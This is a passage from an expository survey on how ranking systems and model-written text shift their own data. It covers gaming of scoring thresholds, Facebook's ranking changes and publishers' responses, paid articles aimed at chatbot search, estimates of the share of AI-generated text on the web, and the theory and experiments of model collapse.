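Padding causes concept shift, because reviews that score 20 or more are now less often reliable. Testing causes only covariate shift, because more reviews reach that score but they are reliable as often as before. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes the two kinds of feature as causal, if changing them changes the true outcome, and proxy, if changing them changes only the score.

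Making padding impossible would not be enough to get the platform the better result. Reviewers would still not pay $40 for a test to earn a recommendation worth $20. A review that starts at 10 points needs five tests, so the recommendation would have to be worth $200. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) assumes, as is common, that real improvement costs more than gaming. In the theoretical model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold choose gaming that is cheaper but might fail over improvement that would certainly succeed.

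The platform could also raise its threshold to 30 points. Reviews that started with 20 or more could still reach it for $20, but the others could not do so profitably, so the platform would recommend the original 200 again. But even good reviewers would have to pad their tables. The platform would also need to know what padding costs and what a recommendation is worth, and the method works less well if these differ between reviewers.

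The reviewers add something worthless that the platform measures, whereas the mortgage lenders dropped something valuable that loan buyers could not measure. A reviewer with limited time may do both, by padding the table instead of checking the text for mistakes.

### What producers choose to make

A ranking system also affects which kinds of content are worth making. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, represent each user and item as a list of numbers. The recommender multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results and shows each user the item with the highest total. Each producer tries to maximise the number of users it wins minus its production cost. A central question is whether producers all make similar items or specialise.

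For example, one reader cares only about detail and another only about humour. An article with one unit of detail scores 1 with the first reader and 0 with the second, while an article with one unit of each scores 1 with both. Let an article with $d$ units of detail and $h$ units of humour cost

$$c = \left(\sqrt{d^2+h^2}\right)^{\beta},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that costs rise more steeply. Two specialised articles then cost 2 in total, and one article for both readers costs $2^{\beta/2}$. The general article is cheaper if $\beta$ is below 2, and the specialised ones are cheaper if it is above 2. The variety of content on a platform can therefore depend on production costs as well as on the recommender and its users.

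In this set-up, a producer attracts readers by offering more of what they value. The theory therefore explains variety better than it explains clickbait, which can arise only when what the system scores differs from what is good for the reader.

### Publishers and parties on Facebook

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that produced "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the scoring, based on internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. An angry emoji at first earned as many points as any other emoji reaction, according to The Washington Post (2021).

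That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts did well while news videos and articles about self-care and animals struggled. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

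Both statements come from people with an interest in the outcome. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. Posting records from Poland give mixed evidence. An analysis for The Washington Post found that negative posts were more likely to spread widely after 2018. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after the 2018 change. The analysis left out unofficial pages, where much of the political conflict took place, and Facebook never named the party that reported the shift.

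Researchers cannot tell what parties chose to write from how widely their posts spread. *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election* is a study of 8,153 coded Facebook posts by parties in twelve countries. Parties wrote fewer negative posts than positive or neutral ones, but people shared the negative ones more. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) found in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* that shares of local US Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of Democratic parties in early 2019, although the Democrats posted more often.

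Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, have better data on supply. They sampled the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and compared posting after the 2018 change with a forecast based on earlier trends. In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast, but the number of political posts hardly differed from the forecast. These figures imply that there were about 13% fewer posts in total than forecast, and that the whole drop was in non-political posts.

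Zaman and colleagues measured what Facebook pages and groups published, not what appeared in people's feeds. They conclude that Facebook filtered out non-political content, but a more direct reading is that non-political pages posted less, perhaps because fewer people saw their posts. They had no comparison group unaffected by the change, so they cannot rule out other reasons for the decline.

A later change to Facebook's ranking gives stronger evidence that publishers respond. In July 2022 the company announced that it was reducing political content by giving less weight to comments and shares. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared print headlines with Facebook posts about the same articles, using data from eleven major American newspapers. Shen measured slant by how much more often Democrats or Republicans in Congress used the same phrases. If $s$ is the slant of the post and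 $p$ that of the print headline, the main regression is

$$|s-p| = b_0|p| + b_1\,(\text{After} \times |p|) + \text{newspaper and date effects} + \text{error},$$

where "After" is 1 following the announcement and 0 before it. In the three weeks on each side, $b_0$ was 0.71 and $b_1$ was −0.30. For each point of slant in print, the gap between print and Facebook therefore fell from 0.71 to 0.41 points. Views per post dropped by 27%, while the share of viewers who engaged and the number of posts hardly changed. This makes a sudden change in readers' tastes an unlikely explanation.

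The result shows that newspapers changed their headlines less for Facebook, not that the headlines became less partisan. In another of Shen's regressions, each point of slant in print was associated with 0.34 points on Facebook before the announcement and 0.63 points after it. When the print headline was slanted, the Facebook version therefore tended to be more slanted than before. The measure of slant is also crude. An article in The New York Times scored −7.17 online and 0 in print, apparently because the print headline shortened "Affordable Care Act" to "Care Act".

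Shen also estimates that about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online would disappear if Facebook's algorithm gave slant no extra weight. This estimate is less certain than the regression results because it comes from an economic model that assumes editors depart from the print headline only to gain views and engagement.

Rewards can also produce more of the content a platform wants. Facebook changed its ranking in 2013 and 2014 to favour high-quality news. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, used German newspapers' print editions as a baseline and found that the newspapers posted about 30% more substantive political news after the changes. Facebook's readers could benefit from this even if journalists did no extra reporting, since a newspaper can post more of the stories it already has.

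### Pages written for chatbots

A chatbot with web search retrieves pages and combines them into one answer, so a company can gain customers by getting its name into those pages. Writing pages for this purpose is called generative engine optimisation. It grew out of search engine optimisation, but a page can succeed without human readers.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped one such business in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, identified the accounts that published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They found 466,357 apparently paid articles from 1,985 accounts on three platforms. On the main platform, Bilibili, the typical account had 9 followers. Articles that recommend or rank products grew from 16% of the network's main Bilibili output in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese chatbots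 added web search.

The researchers then asked nine chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to recommend products in categories that the network promotes. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that names the relevant client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. These figures apply to questions that the network targeted, so they are weak evidence of how often chatbots cite paid articles in general. The network is also only one of many possible suppliers of such articles.

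In a larger test with eight of the chatbots, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named a leading competitor. Tang and colleagues could not observe how often the chatbots would have named the clients without the articles. Clients with more articles were no more likely to be named. Answers named the client 59% of the time when a page they cited also named it and 15% of the time when none did, but well-known brands would produce the same pattern.

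Experiments can isolate the effect of rewriting a page, and they show less impressive results than the industry advertises. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and traced the popular claim of a 40% gain to an experiment that gave a language model five sources and asked it for an answer. Adding quotations to one source raised its share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. The page was already one of the five sources, so the experiment did not test whether a chatbot would find it.

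A later test, C-SEO Bench, found a significant benefit in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject, and gains shrank as more competitors used the same method. In another experiment, which included the search stage, rewriting the body of a page made the system 6% less likely to cite it. Evidence that adapting pages attracts visitors is weaker still. After one website adapted some of its pages for chatbots, its total referrals from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold, but referrals to the pages it had left alone also grew 3.5-fold.

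More sophisticated rewriting may work better. In *E-GEO* (2025), automatically optimised instructions for rewriting product descriptions clearly beat fifteen rules of thumb. When the researchers told the ranking model to flag questionable content, optimisation moved towards less manipulative text. As with the product reviews, how producers respond depends on which changes improve their ranking with little effort.

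### How far producers resemble lenders

Producers clearly change easy-to-change features that a system measures, such as headlines and article formats. There is much less evidence that they drop time-consuming or expensive work that the system doesn't measure. Shen compared two headlines for the same article, so the reporting was identical by design. The complaints from BuzzFeed and the Polish party concern the choice of topics and tone, not how carefully anyone checked facts.

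The paid articles in China come closer. Many accounts reuse the same title templates, which suggests that little original work goes into each article. But the accounts did not give up careful work to write them. Of the main Bilibili accounts, 68% published a paid article as their first post. Accounts active in both 2024 and 2025 hardly changed their formats, and the growth in rankings and recommendations came mostly from new accounts. The mix of producers changed, whereas in the mortgage theory existing lenders changed their behaviour. However, the same agencies may run both old and new accounts.

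An agency that uses disposable accounts also resembles a lender that sells its loans, because neither bears much of the loss if its product turns out badly. A newspaper with regular readers has more to lose. The kind of adaptation seen in the mortgage market is therefore most likely among producers without a reputation to protect.

Platforms see clicks and comments within hours, but these can stay high while quality falls. By the summer after the 2018 change, Facebook's surveys had found that many users thought their feeds had become worse. The company first reduced one of the responsible features, for posts about health and civic affairs, in the spring of 2020. This took about as long as the 24 months over which researchers counted mortgage defaults, but Facebook had evidence of a problem within months. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Mark Zuckerberg later resisted a broader fix if it would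 reduce engagement.

Chatbot operators may have to wait longer for evidence, because a person who follows a bad recommendation usually buys the product elsewhere, and the operator may never learn how the purchase turned out. Operators can still look for accounts that post about the same client together, as Tang and colleagues did. This check is also harder to evade than a ban on one format. Titles that promised a ranking made up 50% of the network's paid articles on Bilibili in December 2025. A national television programme exposed the practice in March 2026, and by September 2026 their share had fallen to 18%, while titles phrased as a buyer's question had become more common.

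## How much web text is now written by models

Pages written with a chatbot, including those meant to influence chatbots, stay on the public web, where crawlers can collect them for training later models. Authors seldom label these pages, so researchers estimate their share by running samples of the web through detectors, which are programs that predict whether a model wrote a text.

Some detectors, such as the company Pangram's free Open Pangram, are models trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Binoculars instead measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, and treats very predictable text as machine-written. It therefore tends to flag text that language models have memorised. For this reason, the system that He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) built on Binoculars in *DeGenTWeb* misclassified a website hosting the Bible as machine-written.

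### Correcting for a detector's errors

A detector's false-positive rate $f$ is the share of human-written pages that it flags, and its false-negative rate $m$ is the share of model-written pages that it misses. If models wrote a share $p$ of all pages, the detector flags a share

$$q = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

Researchers can measure $f$ on pages from before 2022, when models wrote hardly any web text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that Open Pangram flags 4.5% of such pages in English. They measured $m$ on text known to come from models, and Open Pangram missed about 27.5% of the fully machine-written English texts.

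Suppose the detector flags 2,490 of 10,000 English pages, or 24.9%. The formula gives a true share of $0.204/0.68 = 30\%$. Of the 3,000 model-written pages, the detector flags 2,175 and misses 825, and it wrongly flags 315 of the other 7,000.

When model-written text is rare, the correction lowers the estimate instead of raising it. If the detector flags 6% of pages, the true share is about 2%. With these error rates, the raw count is too high when the true share is below 14% and too low when it is above, so an uncorrected series understates growth.

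Detectors' error rates on test collections may not hold for real pages. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that, in one medical journal, a detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model. Some of those authors may have used it only for light editing, which is harder to detect.

### The estimate from Common Crawl

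Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They let the false-positive rate vary with a page's language, length, domain type and position in the web's network of links. They then reweighted the sample to represent every page in each snapshot with at least 500 characters of main text.

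They estimate that 23.6% of these pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with model-generated or model-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 23.6% |
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least linked sites | 27.5% |
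| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| On .com domains | 29.5% |
| On .edu domains | 6.1% |
| On .gov domains | 5.8% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |

A site is central if many other central sites link to it. The most central group contains about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The least linked group contains 90% of all domains, mostly small businesses, local clubs and personal sites. Adjusting for language, length and type of domain barely changes the differences between central and little-linked sites.

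The published margin of error for the overall figure, 22.9% to 24.4%, is too narrow. No one has a set of recent web pages known to be human-written, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more model-written text or more false positives. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021. Variants of that assumption give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. Assuming the error rates never changed gives 27.7%, but fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift continuously, and the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

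The result also rests mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. Another detector, Binoculars, caught between 34% and 73% of model-written texts in tests but flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent English pages that Open Pangram flagged. The corrected share is still about 2% for December 2021, whereas a newer commercial detector from Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, so the corrected estimate probably still includes some false positives.

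He, Ardi and colleagues provide a useful check because they used only Binoculars. They judged whole websites by the pattern of scores across 15 pages, so errors on single pages matter less, and their method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of sites from 2014. They found that 20.9% of sites in Common Crawl between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of machine text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They consider this a lower bound, since free detectors often miss text from the newest models. A share of sites is not directly comparable with a share of pages, but the result makes it unlikely that only a few percent of pages are machine-written.

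### Why other estimates range from 10% to 50%

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest recent estimate. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, gives the highest. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive instead of Common Crawl for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*.

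| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

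Much of the variation comes from whether a study measures all web pages or only new ones. A snapshot of the web includes pages too old for a chatbot to have written. Bestvater and colleagues' figures are about 10% for the whole snapshot and 35% for dated pages published since ChatGPT's release. If the dated pages were typical, pages published since the release would make up about 29% of the snapshot, since 35% of 29% is about 10%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset.

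The share also depends on which pages a study counts. Graphite counted only articles and lists, and left out shop pages, company home pages and forums. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, according to Visokay and colleagues, so a tiny site counted as much as a huge one. This probably raised their figure, because model-written text is more common on sites that few others link to. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* notes that some paywalled publishers block Common Crawl, which could raise the share in any study that uses it. According to Axios, a 2022 Europol report forecast that the share would reach 90% by 2026. All of the figures here are well below that.

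Bestvater and colleagues found 10% and Visokay and colleagues found 32.8%, a difference that is harder to explain. Both figures describe the stock of English pages in Common Crawl in the summer of 2026, and both teams used Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for detector error, but a correction would change their estimate little. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of their pages from before ChatGPT. If it also missed 27.5% of model-written pages, the formula would raise their 10% to about 13%.

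The choice of pages explains more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues excluded the pages with little text, about 42% of the total, and removed menus and footers from the rest. They calculate that without these steps the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. Pew's 10% lies outside that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it, so part of the gap remains unexplained. The teams also chose the detector's cut-off score in different ways, which may account for some of it.

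Graphite's series seems to conflict with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found. Its share of new articles reached 49.6% in early 2025 and was 49.9% a year later. Let $s$ be the model-written share of the stock, $F$ the share among new pages, and $r$ the rate at which new pages replace old ones. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = r(F-s).$$

If $F$ and $r$ stay constant, growth slows as $s$ rises. Growth can speed up only if model-written text spreads to pages other than articles, new pages replace old ones faster, or site owners begin rewriting existing pages with a model. Any of these could happen while the model-written share of new articles stays at one half.

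### From the web to the training data

Developers filter out most of a web crawl before training on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested the filters from two public datasets, FineWeb and C4, on Common Crawl pages that had passed a language check. FineWeb's filters kept 33.2% of the pages and C4's kept 46.8%. If 24% of pages are model-written before filtering, and filters keep model-written and human-written pages at the same rate, the share stays at 24%. It falls to 14% if model-written pages are half as likely to be kept as human-written ones, and rises to 32% if they are one and a half times as likely.

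Common filters probably do not remove much model-written text. *Olmo 3* describes filters for very short documents, repeated text and stock phrases like "items in cart". Chatbots write tidy prose that should pass these filters easily. He, Ardi and colleagues counted only pages that pass a filter designed for training data, and still found that text on a fifth of sites was mostly machine-written. Removing short pages may raise the share of model-written text, since it is about twice as common on long pages.

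Some developers also use a classifier to select high-quality pages. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the classifier used for the predecessor of Olmo 3 was trained partly on model-generated instructions as examples of good text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score for educational quality. Such classifiers may therefore favour model-written text, but these findings don't directly measure how much of it they let through.

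A developer could lower the share of model-written text by favouring well-linked sites, but using only the most central sites would still leave 11.6% and would discard 97% of the pages. Wikipedia has a lower share. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimates that 4.36% of the English articles created in August 2024 contained significant amounts of AI-generated text, and most of Wikipedia is older than that.

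Corpora that include older archives contain a much smaller share of model-written text than new pages do. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose training data include FineWeb-2, a dataset built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots taken between summer 2013 and April 2024. ChatGPT was available for only the last 17 months of that period. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) predicts little AI-generated text in its data from before 2023, but a growing share in newer crawls. If half of a corpus came from pages archived before 2022 and half from the August 2026 snapshot, about 12% of it would be model-written. But developers need new pages to cover recent events, and the share there is closer to the 35% or 50% found in studies of newly published pages.

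These figures give only a rough idea of what any particular model's training data contains. The web text for Olmo 3 runs to the end of 2024, when the estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply a share of about 16% for English pages. The share in the corpus is probably lower if it includes many pages from earlier crawls. Outsiders cannot make even this kind of estimate for developers that do not disclose their data. *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that developers must assume that any large crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree.

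### Synthetic data made on purpose

Developers also deliberately add model-written text to their training data. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a language model to rewrite web pages that filters had discarded, then mixed the results with ordinary web text in equal parts. Models trained on the mixture performed better. At least half of such a corpus is model-written, a larger share than in any of the estimates for existing web pages. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes a corpus of generated textbooks with 32 billion tokens.

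A developer that generates its own data chooses the model, the source material and the amount, and can check the result. *Beyond Rephrasing* searched its textbooks for passages that overlapped with test questions and removed 579 books. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a similar search of 10.5 million generated documents, which found overlaps in 0.057%. If synthetic documents make a model worse, the developer knows which ones to remove.

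The developer doesn't know which model wrote a page of unplanned text or what the prompt was. The text also differs from human writing in ways no developer chose. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant link between the share of AI text in a month's pages and the rate of factual errors.

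Both kinds of text change the training distribution, but unplanned text is the clearer case of self-induced shift because it enters the training data through people's use of deployed models. A developer also cannot simply decide to leave it out. In the earlier example of 10,000 pages, deleting every page that the detector flags would remove 315 human-written pages and leave 825 model-written ones, reducing the model-written share from 30% to 11%.

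## What model-written text does to later models

A model that trains on text from earlier models learns their mistakes along with what they got right. If its own output reaches the next training set, it passes on those mistakes and new ones of its own. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or diversity model collapse. They have disagreed since 2023 about how serious the danger is, partly because they use the term for different things.

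### How small errors build up

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, the bell curve defined by its mean and variance. Suppose the adults of a large town have a mean height of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm (a variance of 100). A researcher measures 100 of them, fits a normal distribution as the first model, and generates 100 artificial heights from it. The second model is fitted only to those artificial heights and generates another 100 for the third, and so on.

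The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. That variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Points lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so with $n$ points the estimate is too low by an average factor of $1-1/n$. The next sample then comes from a narrower curve, and the fit to that sample is narrower still. After $t$ generations,

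$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2.$$

With 100 points, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation, and about 37% of it is left after 100 generations.

The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the mean of the curve it came from, and nothing pulls the next generation back towards 170 cm. After $t$ generations, the expected squared error of the mean is $\sigma_0^2 - \mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]$, which equals the variance the models have lost on average.

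| Generations | Expected variance | Median variance | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 82 | 3.1 cm |
| 50 | 61 | 36 | 6.3 cm |
| 100 | 37 | 13 | 8.0 cm |
| 200 | 13 | 2 | 9.3 cm |

In half of all runs, less than 13% of the variance is left after 100 generations. This median is lower than the expected variance because a few runs keep more of their variance by chance, which raises the average.

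How fast the variance shrinks depends on the sample size. With a million heights per generation, the expected variance would take a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value. Random sampling error alone would therefore degrade anything as large as a web crawl very slowly.

### The first language-model experiment

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) made the problem famous. It included a test on a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. The researchers trained the model further on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process.

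They measured the results by perplexity on real text. To calculate it, a researcher averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this average is the log-perplexity, or loss. Perplexity is its exponential, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20.

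Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined these results in *Position*. Perplexity rose over the first generations, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The later models mostly produced text to which the first model would also have assigned a high probability, but they began to add sequences that it would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues found only a slight loss of quality in a variant that kept 10% of the original articles in every round.

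A model whose perplexity is up to 50% higher than its ancestor's is clearly worse but not useless, and the damage did not keep growing. The experiment is also an extreme case, because in the main version no model after the first received any real text.

### What happens when old data stay in the training set

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected to the assumption that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. Old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. They compared replacement with accumulation, in which every model trains on the original data plus everything all earlier models wrote.

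In the simplest version, an outcome depends on $d$ features through fixed weights, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ real examples. It then generates new outcomes for the same features, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. The test error is how far the $n$th model's predictions lie from the true relation, in squared terms and leaving out the noise that no model can predict. For replacement, Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already shown in 2024 that

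$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n,$$

which grows without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that for accumulation

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Under replacement, each model inherits all of its predecessor's error and adds its own in full. Under accumulation, the $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the weights by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The $1/i^2$ terms add up to no more than about 1.64, however many batches there are.

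The table shows this calculation for ten features, 111 examples per batch and a noise variance of 1. The middle column covers an intermediate case, in which the developer throws away the old data but has the latest model write a larger dataset each time. The terms are then $1/i$, and their sum grows slowly but without bound.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
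|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Limit | None | None | 0.164 |

By generation 100, real data make up only 1% of the accumulated total, yet the error is still only 63% above the first model's.

Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and started each generation from scratch. Loss rose steadily when each generation's data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Accumulation also gives later models more data and more training steps, so they tested replacement with datasets of the same growing size. Loss still rose, though more slowly, as the theory predicts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in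 this experiment came from models.

Accumulating data also kept the loss roughly constant for a model that generates the shapes of molecules, but it only slowed the decline of a model that generates faces. After several generations, the face model still varied major features such as gender but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. An earlier experiment described in the paper used a different kind of image model and much less data, and quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

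Developers also depart somewhat from strict accumulation. With a fixed computing budget, they train on a selection of all the available text, so new text displaces some of the old. Schaeffer and colleagues report that loss seems to level off in this case too, but they know of no proof.

### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse.

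| Definition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss increase | Loss on real data rises fast and far |
| Any loss increase | Loss is higher than with real data alone |
| Diverging loss | Loss grows without limit over the generations |
| Collapsing variance | Outputs become nearly identical |
| Changed scaling law | Extra data improve the model at a different rate than real data would |
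| Lost or merged modes | Whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together |
| Lost tails | Rare kinds of example disappear |
| Invented content | Outputs appear that real data would never contain |

The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed at that level. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who took collapse to mean diverging loss, cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

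Even in the height example, whether the error diverges depends on a small choice of method. Many statisticians estimate a variance by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, to correct its downward bias. The expected variance then stays at 100 cm², while the expected squared error of the mean grows by 1 cm² every generation. With maximum likelihood, which divides by $n$, that error never exceeds 100 cm². Measured by a relative of the earth mover's distance, as Shumailov and colleagues did, only the corrected version diverges. Yet in a typical run both versions eventually lose nearly all their variety. A theorem about diverging error can therefore be of little use in judging whether a model's output is becoming narrower.

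*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), is the most serious challenge to the optimists. They study a simplified learning problem in which a fixed share of the training data comes from a model that differs from reality by a fixed amount. They find that beyond some point, adding more of this mixture stops improving the new model, even if as little as 1% of the data is synthetic.

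The height example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 1% of the heights in a dataset come from a model whose average is 10 cm too high. The dataset's mean is then 0.1 cm too high, whatever its size. With $N$ heights, the expected squared error is about

$$\frac{100}{N} + 0.01.$$

With 10,000 heights, the squared error is 0.02 cm². With a million, it is still just over 0.01 cm², because more data reduces the random error but not the bias from the synthetic data. A million real heights would bring the squared error down to 0.0001 cm².

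The two camps compare the new model with different baselines. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare it with the first model and find that it is never much worse. Dohmatob and colleagues compare it with a model trained on the same amount of real data. In the linear example, a hundred batches of real data would have reduced the error from 0.1 to about 0.001. The accumulated data raise it to 0.163, which is a success by the first standard but a failure by the second, since the other 99 batches increased the error instead of reducing it.

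Schaeffer and colleagues also differ from *Strong Model Collapse* on whether synthetic data can improve. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the generator's bias fixed while the dataset grows. Schaeffer and colleagues expect both real and synthetic text to improve as models and filters get better, which would lower the minimum error. They also argue that new real text will keep arriving, but leave open whether its share will shrink to zero.

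Dohmatob and colleagues are right that error has a floor whenever biased data make up a constant share of the training set and the developer cannot tell them apart from the rest. But their theorem doesn't show how high that floor is for web text. How much a bias matters also depends on the use, since a bias of 0.1 cm that would ruin a precision instrument makes no difference to a clothes shop.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in loss is unlikely, that models will lose some rare content, and that the effect on scaling laws is unknown. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so their assessment of the debate is not independent. Their argument that replacement is unrealistic is still convincing, since no large developer is known to discard all human text after each model.

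### Rare content, filters and watermarks

One of Schaeffer and colleagues' arguments is too reassuring because it is based on the time to total collapse, and rare items disappear long before that. If each model simply copied the frequencies in its training data and then generated a new dataset of $D$ items to replace the old one, the expected time until only one kind of item was left would be proportional to $D$ times the entropy of the original data, a measure of their variety. For a dataset the size of the web, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing. But an item expected to appear once in the new dataset has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all, and it can then never return. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that rare content is lost sooner than total collapse occurs.

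Language models also don't copy frequencies faithfully. Developers often set them to favour likely tokens, because this makes answers more reliable. Filters that prefer ordinary, tidy text have a similar effect. Suppose a filter in the height example removes every value more than two standard deviations from the mean, which is about 5% of them. The variance then falls by 23% a generation, and after ten generations only 8% of it is left, compared with 90% under sampling error alone. Larger samples don't prevent this, because the filter removes the same share of values at any sample size. In the TinyStories experiments, loss under replacement rose faster when the models favoured likely tokens more strongly.

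Adding model-written text to the earlier training data, instead of replacing that data, slows this narrowing but does not stop it. Suppose that 100 of every million documents are in a certain dialect, and that each model uses the dialect half as often as it appears in the training data. Each generation adds a million documents.

| | Dialect documents per million, under replacement | Under accumulation |
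|---|---|---|
| Original data | 100 | 100 |
| Training data for the 10th model | 0.2 | 35 |
| Training data for the 100th model | Practically none | 11 |

All 100 original documents are still in the accumulated data, so developers who wanted more of the dialect could find and repeat them. But they might never notice the need if they looked only at average loss. If rare content makes up 0.1% of a test set and the loss on it doubles from 4 to 8, the average rises by only 0.004.

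A filter can also improve the next model if it adds information that the generator lacked. Running generated code, for example, shows whether it works, and the next model can learn from the programs that do. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their theory, an outside checker can make each new model better for a while, but repeated retraining eventually makes the models match the checker's judgments. If the checker is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

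The choice of filter therefore matters more than the amount of model-written text. A test that a program either passes or fails has little bias, but a classifier that scores text higher for sounding like an encyclopedia may have a good deal, and it would remove text written in dialect as well as spam.

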